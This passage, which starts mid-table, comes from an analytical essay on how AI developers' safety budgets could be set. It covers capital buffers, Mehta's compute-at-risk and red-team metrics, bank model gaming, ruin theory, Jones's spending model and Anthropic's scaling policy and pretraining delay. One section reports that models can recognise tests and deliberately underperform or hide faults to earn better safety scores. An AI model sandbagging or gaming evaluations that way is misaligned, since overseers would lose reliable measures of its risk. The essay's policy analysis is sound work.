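| General and audited | Results of standard tests and attacks by outside experts | 5–10% | $0.8–1.7bn |
| Highly capable and opaque | Little or nothing | 20–35% or more | $3.4–5.9bn |

These amounts assume that all of Anthropic's revenue is token revenue. They round to the same figures whether that revenue was $16.8bn, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, or $17.0bn, as the company later filed.

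Claude probably belongs in the top tier, because it can act on its own and nobody can verify its reasoning. Anthropic could still cite its outside audits to argue for the middle tier, and it would push hard because the difference might be worth as much as $5bn a quarter.

Even the low end of the top tier is more than Anthropic earned in the quarter. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which comes to about $2.5bn and excludes share-based pay and charitable charges. But Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. If the rule applied to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, the buffer would be $14–24bn, which the company could fill from cash it already holds.

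Anthropic would lose the use of the money in its buffer. Suppose that its investors want a return of 12% and the buffer earns 4% in government bonds. A buffer of $24bn, or 35% of revenue, then costs $1.9bn a year. Cutting it to 10% of revenue would free $17bn and save about $1.4bn a year, so the company would have a reason to spend up to that much on making its models easier to verify. Chatwell wants the rule to create this incentive. Chatwell also expects investors to treat the buffer as a drag on future earnings, which would make safer developers more valuable, and thinks that developers would take longer to assess new models. However, Chatwell does not expect the rule to stop the race between developers.

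The incentive works only if a developer can reach a lower tier. Formal proof suits narrow programs with exact rules. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that today's most advanced models come from an opaque training process, and that nobody specifies their workings by hand. They call for research into provably safe designs because current designs can't provide that guarantee. Chatwell accepts that proof alone is not alignment, and would combine it with attacks by testers and studies of how a model behaves.

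### Mehta's buffers of testing and restrictions

Mehta's proposal covers models that developers use internally. These are often a developer's most capable models, and most regulation applies only once a product is released.

The proposal includes a system in which developers' evaluation teams, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of misalignment to a government office. The office would pass each report to a specialist group, such as one for cyberattacks or loss of control, and the group would have agreed in advance how to respond. Specialists from the developers could join these groups but would stand aside from cases involving their employers.

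The other part sets the buffers, using three measures. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much a misaligned model could affect:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

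Weighted red-team hours measure how hard experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ h_i·ι_i·α_i

Tester i works for h_i hours. The weight ι_i is higher for testers who are independent of the developer, and α_i is higher for those with more access to the model's internals.

The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools, both under attack and on long tasks.

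A model with a high ECAR, few weighted hours or a low robustness score needs a larger buffer of safety budget, time and independent audits. Developers whose failure would affect the whole industry would face the strictest rules, as the largest banks do.

The buffers also tighten when capabilities surge. Mehta's surge index tracks how fast ECAR has grown across the leading developers, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks. Regulators would have to respond to the index publicly but could overrule it. Tightening is meant to slow a race already under way, and Mehta thinks rules that relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government. A year's notice would be far too long for AI, so the index looks back over weeks or a few quarters.

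The definition of A works against this. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, every other model's A halves, and so does its ECAR, although none of those models has become safer. A surge in autonomy could therefore loosen the basic requirement for most of the industry just as the surge index tightened it. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate, but a fixed one would avoid the problem.

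### The worked example

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, an imaginary research agent with about 400 users, all inside one company. Every threshold is illustrative.

| Input | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing (C) | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | – |
| Autonomy (A) | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 |
| Reach (R) | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 |

Model X has broad access to tools and a lasting memory, but cannot release code by itself. Its reach is above the minimum because it writes code that later goes into the company's products. The best estimates give

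ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X would fall below it. But Mehta uses the upper end of each range, which gives

ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

and puts Model X in the top tier. The purpose is to make secrecy expensive, since a developer that discloses less gets wider ranges and a larger buffer. Mehta attributes the result to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. Raising autonomy alone to 0.85 gives only 3.8 × 10²⁵, though, so it is the uncertainty about reach that moves Model X up a tier.

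The testing record looks like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Top-tier models need 1,000 weighted hours. Model X is 412 short, although its developer's own team alone logged 1,200 hours before weighting. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses dangerous requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably on long, unfamiliar tasks.

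The developer must therefore restrict where Model X can send data, and stop it from writing code for products until an independent audit is done. The developer can't give the model more users or tools, and must commission an independent evaluation before asking for a new assessment.

An independent tester with full access could close the 412-hour gap with 412 hours of work. The developer's own staff would need about 1,370 hours, or roughly eight months for one person. If one extra employee can close the gap, the threshold is too low to change a large developer's budget, and a serious version of the rule would need a much higher one.

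### Paying for harm or making it less likely

Model X has no customers and so earns no token revenue. Chatwell's rule would therefore require no money for it, while Mehta's would restrict it immediately. Revenue can also fall without any model becoming safer. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters. In the top tier, that would have lowered the required buffer by $120–210m.

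Holding money in a buffer also doesn't change the chance or size of a loss. A $24bn buffer could compensate some victims, but it would cover about 0.5% of a $5tn loss. It wouldn't give Anthropic more to lose, because the company already has the cash, but it would stop Anthropic from spending that cash on computing contracts before a loss. Any other benefit depends on the buffer's cost changing what the developer does.

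One reader objected that people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction, whereas banks hold capital because they pose financial risks. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harm matters more, but said the financial side is tangible and probably the only part that policymakers can control. Chatwell also prefers a capital buffer to fines, because a developer trying to maximise its return on shareholders' money would not save up for fines.

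However, policymakers can control more than money. They can require a test or forbid a model to write to outside systems, and Mehta's buffers consist of such measures. In the terms used earlier, testing is self-protection because it can reveal a fault before anyone relies on the model, and isolation is self-insurance because it limits the damage if nobody finds the fault. Mehta notes that a central bank can lend to banks whose buffers have failed, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned system has spread, which is a further reason to act beforehand.

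### Risk weights without a record of losses

A bank can estimate a loan's risk weight from thousands of earlier loans, but no comparable data supports Chatwell's percentages or Mehta's thresholds. ECAR measures how far the damage could spread but doesn't include the probability that the model is misaligned. A robustness score might be related to that probability, but nobody knows whether a score of 0.62 means a 0.04% or a 4% chance of disaster.

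Mehta anticipates the criticism that the scheme risks "importing the appearance of rigour" and so giving false assurance. Mehta replies that the measures are only a starting point, which trials would calibrate or prove wrong, and that making a developer write down and defend an estimate is useful even when the estimate is poor. This is a fair defence of a trial. It is a weaker defence of a permanent rule, because a trial can measure how quickly people respond to an incident but not how often catastrophes happen.

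Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the paths from a dangerous capability to harm, that independent experts audit these risk models, and that regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. They point out that a capability test measures only a source of risk, so its score is an input to the risk model and can't replace the model's result. Their approach is more thorough than a tier or a score, but a regulator using it would still need the probabilities.

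### What banks did with their own risk models

Even good data would not be enough if developers could choose how to use it. Basel II, the standard before Basel III, let large banks estimate how likely a borrower was to default and used those estimates to set the banks' capital requirements. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines what happened in Germany after 2007.

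German banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages. A company could therefore have loans from two large banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, with only one bank's estimate affecting how much capital that bank needed. The estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%. If banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new rules, they would have needed 76% more capital, or another €34.7bn.

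The banks probably knew they were underestimating risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans that they reported as safer, and the underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital. The worst underestimates were on new loans rather than on loans to existing customers, so a supervisor watching for sudden revisions when the rules changed would have missed the problem. Supervisors had approved all the models behind these estimates before banks could use them.

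Basel III now limits what a bank can gain this way. The risk-weighted assets a bank reports from its models can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's models give 76 and the standard formula gives 140. The bank must use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, which raises its minimum capital by a third. The rule is a floor, though Mehta describes it as a cap on the modelled figure.

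Mehta would copy this approach by using standard tables to score autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own scores and the standard ones, and outside auditors could penalise serious misreporting. The measures would also serve as checks on one another, since a developer couldn't lower its buffer by skipping tests. To counter gaming, Chatwell would have independent alignment researchers produce or check the measurements.

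An AI model, unlike a bank loan, might behave differently when a supervisor is watching. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. A model that similarly hid its faults would get a high robustness score, and its developer would be assigned a smaller buffer. Developers could cause a milder version of this problem by training models on tasks similar to those in the standard tests. Independent testers with full access would help, and the weights in Mehta's formula favour developers that use them. But a standard table cannot correct a score that is based on misleading behaviour during the test.

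### Do the rules favour large companies?

In Germany, a capital reform meant to make banking safer helped the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Only they could afford the approved risk models, and Behn and colleagues found that they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the older rules.

Chatwell's scale sets low requirements for small companies with narrow models. But even though the requirement is a percentage of revenue, a start-up with a general model would find it much harder than Anthropic to set aside a third of its revenue. Mehta proposes matching the requirements to a developer's capability and reach, and offering small developers free compliance tools, grants and supervised trials. That should work reasonably well while dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing, because small companies can't train them, but it would work less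 well if the amount needed fell.

It also matters who writes the tests. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body under government supervision, like the ones that oversee American stockbrokers. It could require expert testers to attack every model before its release. Each developer would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The obvious danger is that developers would write lenient rules for themselves. The paper responds that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would bring this into the open.

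Mehta also worries about the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. The proposed safeguards include an expiry date for the law and legal limits on how officials use the data. The American agencies Mehta has in mind currently have no power to demand the reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary trial.

### Supervision that needs no price

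Bank regulators also use tools that don't require them to estimate the probability of a disaster or the value of preventing one. In a stress test, they check whether a bank would survive a particular bad year, such as one with 10% unemployment and a crash in share prices. The Federal Reserve has kept its models secret so that banks can't tailor their accounts to them, and has blocked dividends at banks that failed the test.

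How well a stress test works depends heavily on its secrecy and severity. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee American mortgages, easily passed their regulator's stress tests before 2008 and then needed $191bn of public money. The law required the regulator to show them how the test worked, and nobody had updated the test's model with new data. House prices fell by 13% in the test's worst scenario, but by 18% in the crisis.

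A stress test for an AI developer would examine its operations more than its finances. Mehta suggests exercises in which an insider uses a company's own AI agent to steal a model, or an attacker tampers with the software used for training. Observers would measure how long the attack went unnoticed and how quickly anyone responded. The exercises could also test the shutdown plan that Mehta wants each developer to have, modelled on the "living wills" in which banks explain how to close them safely. An exercise covers only dangers that someone has imagined, but it could show, for example, that a company takes two days to switch off a model, which is useful to know even without an estimate of how likely a shutdown is to be needed.

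Independent validation is harder to do well. The validator should not have built the model, should not report to anyone who gains from a favourable result, and should compare old predictions with what happened. Nobody made that comparison at Silicon Valley Bank. A developer could predict before each release how many dangerous requests would get past its filters, and a validator could compare that prediction with the actual count three months later. If the team repeatedly underestimated the number, that would be a reason to distrust its estimates of rarer events.

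Test results also have to reach people who can act on them, which apparently did not happen at Silicon Valley Bank. A developer's directors should receive a regular risk report that lists failed tests, broken limits, and every change to a test's assumptions, including who approved each change. The list of changes may be the most valuable part because it would expose managers who improve their results by altering assumptions, as managers at Silicon Valley Bank did.

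Britain also holds individual managers responsible. Since 2016, each major area of a bank's work has had a named senior manager, whom regulators can fine or ban for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Chatwell credits such rules with giving banks a reason to strengthen their risk departments. An AI developer could likewise name one officer to sign the risk report, give that officer the power to halt a release, and keep their pay independent of the share price. No officer could cover the losses from a catastrophe, but a regulator could remove one for ignoring a failed test, long before any catastrophe happened.

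## What can set the budget when the loss cannot be recovered from?

Capital rules assume that a bank or insurer can recover from a bad year by keeping its profits or raising more money. After the worst harms that AI developers warn about, nobody would be left to do either. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

and no gain in the other years could make up for it.

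### Why the average misleads

Suppose that a society can grow by 3% a year safely, or by 5% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The table shows its wealth as a multiple of today's:

| Years | Safe path | Risky path, if society survives | Chance of surviving | Average on the risky path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 19 | 132 | 37% | 48 |
| 200 | 369 | 17,293 | 13% | 2,317 |

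The risky path has the higher average wealth at every date, and its lead keeps growing even as the chance that anyone is still alive shrinks towards zero. An optimiser that maximised average final wealth would therefore choose it. An insurer can rely on averages because premiums from customers who have no fire cover the losses of those who do, but wealth can't be transferred from futures in which humanity survives to those in which it doesn't.

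Averages are still useful if they measure how well people live rather than how much they own. A developer could also set its budget by capping the probability of ruin, or by refusing to take the next step until it has met certain safety conditions.

### A ceiling on the chance of ruin

The economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors should put safety first. They choose a level of wealth d that would be a disaster, then make falling to it as unlikely as possible. If an investment has an average outcome μ and a standard deviation σ, then whatever the shape of its distribution,

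P(outcome ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

so the investor picks the investment with the highest (μ − d)/σ. With disaster at $80m, an average of $110m with a standard deviation of $10m scores 3, and the chance of disaster is at most 11%. An average of $120m with a standard deviation of $20m scores 2, and the limit is 25%. Roy's investor takes the smaller average. In 1955 Lester Telser turned the idea into a ceiling, under which the investor takes the highest average available among investments whose chance of disaster is below a chosen figure.

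Like value-at-risk, both rules ignore how far an outcome falls below the threshold, but that doesn't matter if the threshold is extinction, because no outcome can fall below it.

Actuaries have a related body of work called ruin theory. It follows an insurer that starts with capital u, collects premiums steadily and pays claims at random, and asks how likely it is ever to run out of money. Suppose that claims average $1m, that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, and that premiums exceed average claims by 20%. With u in millions of dollars, the chance of ruin is

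ψ(u) = (1/1.2)·e^(−u/6)

The insurer's chance of ruin is 16% with $10m of capital and 0.6% with $30m, and each extra $4.2m halves it. Heavy-tailed claims are far harder to guard against. If the chance of a claim larger than x is proportional to x^(−1.3), an insurer that already has a lot of capital needs about ten times as much to halve its chance of ruin. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average claim is infinite and no finite premium prevents eventual ruin.

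Capital can't prevent extinction at all, so the developer has to lower the probability itself. In the earlier spending model, safety spending s lowers the yearly chance of a loss from p0 to p0·e^(−ks). The cheapest budget that meets a ceiling p̄ is therefore

s = ln(p0 / p̄) / k

The calculation does not include the size of the loss, so nobody has to put a price on human survival. Someone must still choose p̄, as nuclear regulators have done. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so a plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. This added risk is hard to calculate for a given reactor, so engineers mostly use a simpler target of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

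These goals guide the regulator's decisions and are not legal limits on each plant. Their reliability depends on the calculations behind them. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered a core meltdown, or about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. Most of those reactors weren't subject to American rules, so the meltdowns didn't breach the goal, but they are a reason to doubt very small calculated probabilities, even for machines that engineers understand well.

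A yearly ceiling for each company can also permit a large total risk. Five developers that each kept to a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe would together have a 1% chance of causing one over 20 years. Any constant yearly risk, however low, eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain, so long-run survival requires the risk to keep falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is only about 9.5%.

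### What survival is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people would pay to stay alive. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10m. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual output per person.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society with income y that spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. An extinction risk δ(x) arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Society maximises

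u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts it for delay. At the best budget, the last dollar does as much good by reducing risk as it would by being consumed. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

s / (1 − s) = η·δ·v

Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, which multiply to 1.8%. At these values, society should spend nearly 2% of its income on the problem.

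For a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove only a fraction φ of the initial risk δ0:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−ax)

In the baseline, δ0 is 1%, φ is a half, and spending one whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. Future generations count for nothing. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
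| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the main inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was low and research did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, an initial risk of 0.1% would make the best budget zero.

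In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this analysis to arguments from the welfare of all future people, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices that a democracy could not ask of its citizens.

These results make a good case for spending more than society does now, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

 

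The $10m value is based on how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay they want for a dangerous job, and they may feel differently about everyone dying at once. Nobody has measured how well the spending works, so Jones draws that input evenly from almost the whole possible range. The average of 8.1% is not the best budget for a society that doesn't know which simulation it is in. 8.1% of American output is about $2.4tn a year, far more than today's safety researchers could use.

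Jones also assumes that AI development will go ahead, which leaves out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay that extends one of Jones's earlier models, adds a pause for safety work. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk to get the technology.

### Conditions before training or release

A developer can also promise to train or release a model only after meeting certain safety conditions. It then either spends whatever is needed to meet them or waits, so the promise doesn't set a budget in advance.

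Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, worked this way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

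In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments".

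Anthropic does still promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

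Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then, but it has not promised to. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the assessment's argument depends heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

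The law adds a little pressure to spend on safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves and can change it if they explain why. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a model.

Conditions avoid the need for a probability, but someone still has to judge whether the developer has met them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to 81 times as much. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the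 private version of the report. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. It has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the claim.

Meeting the threshold doesn't stop Anthropic from training. The company plans to log all its important development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to attempt ambitious security projects and publish its findings for outside review. These precautions are useful, but a developer can take them without slowing down.

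### The same developer under each rule

The table below is for a developer whose yearly chance of causing human extinction, without safety spending, could be anywhere from 0.04% to 4%. The same range produced the earlier insurance premiums of $2bn to $200bn for a smaller catastrophe. The first two budgets use the spending model with k = 0.5 per $bn. The first limits the risk to 0.01%, nuclear engineers' target for core damage, and the second is based on valuing each of 340 million American lives at $10m. The next column applies Jones's baseline to the same risk over ten years, and the last shows the risk that remains after a model passes a safety test that fails 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

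| Yearly chance | Budget for a 0.01% ceiling | Budget if lives count | Jones's model, share of US output | Risk left after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | $2.8bn | $13.0bn | 6% | 0.004% |
| 0.4% | $7.4bn | $17.6bn | 30% | 0.04% |
| 4% | $12.0bn | $22.3bn | 51% | 0.44% |

As with the $5tn loss, the budgets vary far less than the risk does, so a cautious developer could plan for a 4% risk. Even a budget of $22.3bn is only a third of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

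Jones's figures are far larger because Jones is much more pessimistic about how much research spending reduces risk. Halving the risk takes $1.4bn in the spending model, while halving only the removable part takes about $30tn in Jones's, which is a year of American output and roughly 20,000 times as much. The 51% also extends Jones's model beyond the risks that Jones considered. Nobody has evidence that could settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

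Pricing the loss works much like capping its probability. In the spending model, the budget that minimises total cost always leaves a risk of 1/(k·L), whatever the initial risk. If American lives are valued at $10m each, the remaining risk is about 6 in 10 million a year, close to the 5 in 10 million that nuclear regulators allow for people living near a plant.

The ceiling and Jones's model lead to very different decisions if some of the risk is impossible to remove. If research can eliminate only half of it, as in Jones's baseline, no budget would meet the 0.01% ceiling in any of the three cases, so the developer would have to stop or wait. Jones's model would still give a budget and let development continue. A ceiling or a condition can require the developer to wait, which matters more for an irreversible loss than the exact size of the budget.

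The test needs no estimate of the initial risk, and it cuts that risk roughly tenfold in every row. But whether that is enough depends on the initial risk, and the remaining risk falls below 0.01% only in the row with the lowest initial risk. Adding a second test would help much less if a model that recognises one test can also recognise the other.

### When rivals decide the outcome

All these rules set one developer's budget, but the total risk depends on what every developer spends. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. If one developer spends $6.44bn on safety, its own risk falls to 0.04%, but the total risk falls only to 4.0%. A planner in charge of all five would divide the same money equally and reduce the total risk to 2.6%.

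No such planner exists, and each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that two developers are each worth $1tn and that a catastrophe would destroy both. A careful developer adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and one that races adds 2.25. If both are careful, each earns $50bn a year. If only one races, it earns $80bn and the other earns $15bn. If both race, they earn $45bn each. After subtracting its average loss from a catastrophe, a developer gets, in billions of dollars:

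| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 45 | −10 |
| Developer races | 55 | 0 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers race and end up with nothing, although both could have had $45bn. Better forecasts would not help, because each developer already knows the exact risk. It would help if one developer promised to be careful as long as the other was, because the other would then be choosing between $45bn and nothing. Anthropic has made a similar promise to match careful competitors, but keeping it depends on seeing what they do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. Audits like those Dean and Larsen propose could provide it, and so reduce risk even if they never uncovered a violation.

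Some people argue that a careful developer should keep racing because its rivals are worse. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic leads and 60% if someone else does, so Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. That conclusion follows from the numbers, but every developer can believe that it would be a safer leader than its rivals. The argument also treats the speed of the race as fixed, whereas Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

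Amodei answers that a leader can also pull rivals towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the table's terms, this makes being careful more profitable. It should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see. His evidence is his own experience of hiring.

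### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of learning from enormous amounts of data, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. It is mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

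A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. The delay is a modest exception to that, and no published rule required it.

Some safety work takes time, no matter how much a developer spends. A security team may need weeks to rebuild a system however many engineers it hires, and some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while. Delay is expensive too, although no safety budget includes it. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6bn in sales. Investors did not seem to mind, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had argued in June that markets reward only the caution they can see, and this delay was public. Outsiders can't tell how much it cost, though.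 Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay to the model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports this estimate and considers it slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns as soon as training resumes.

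The group expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. The median estimates, if the rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, are:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
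|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, and so slows the use of each model to help build the next. These figures come from a quantitative model with very uncertain inputs, and the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to need an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, and that developers can make the risk very small with the right choices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of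 development by 15 January 2027, which is about when its six weeks run out.
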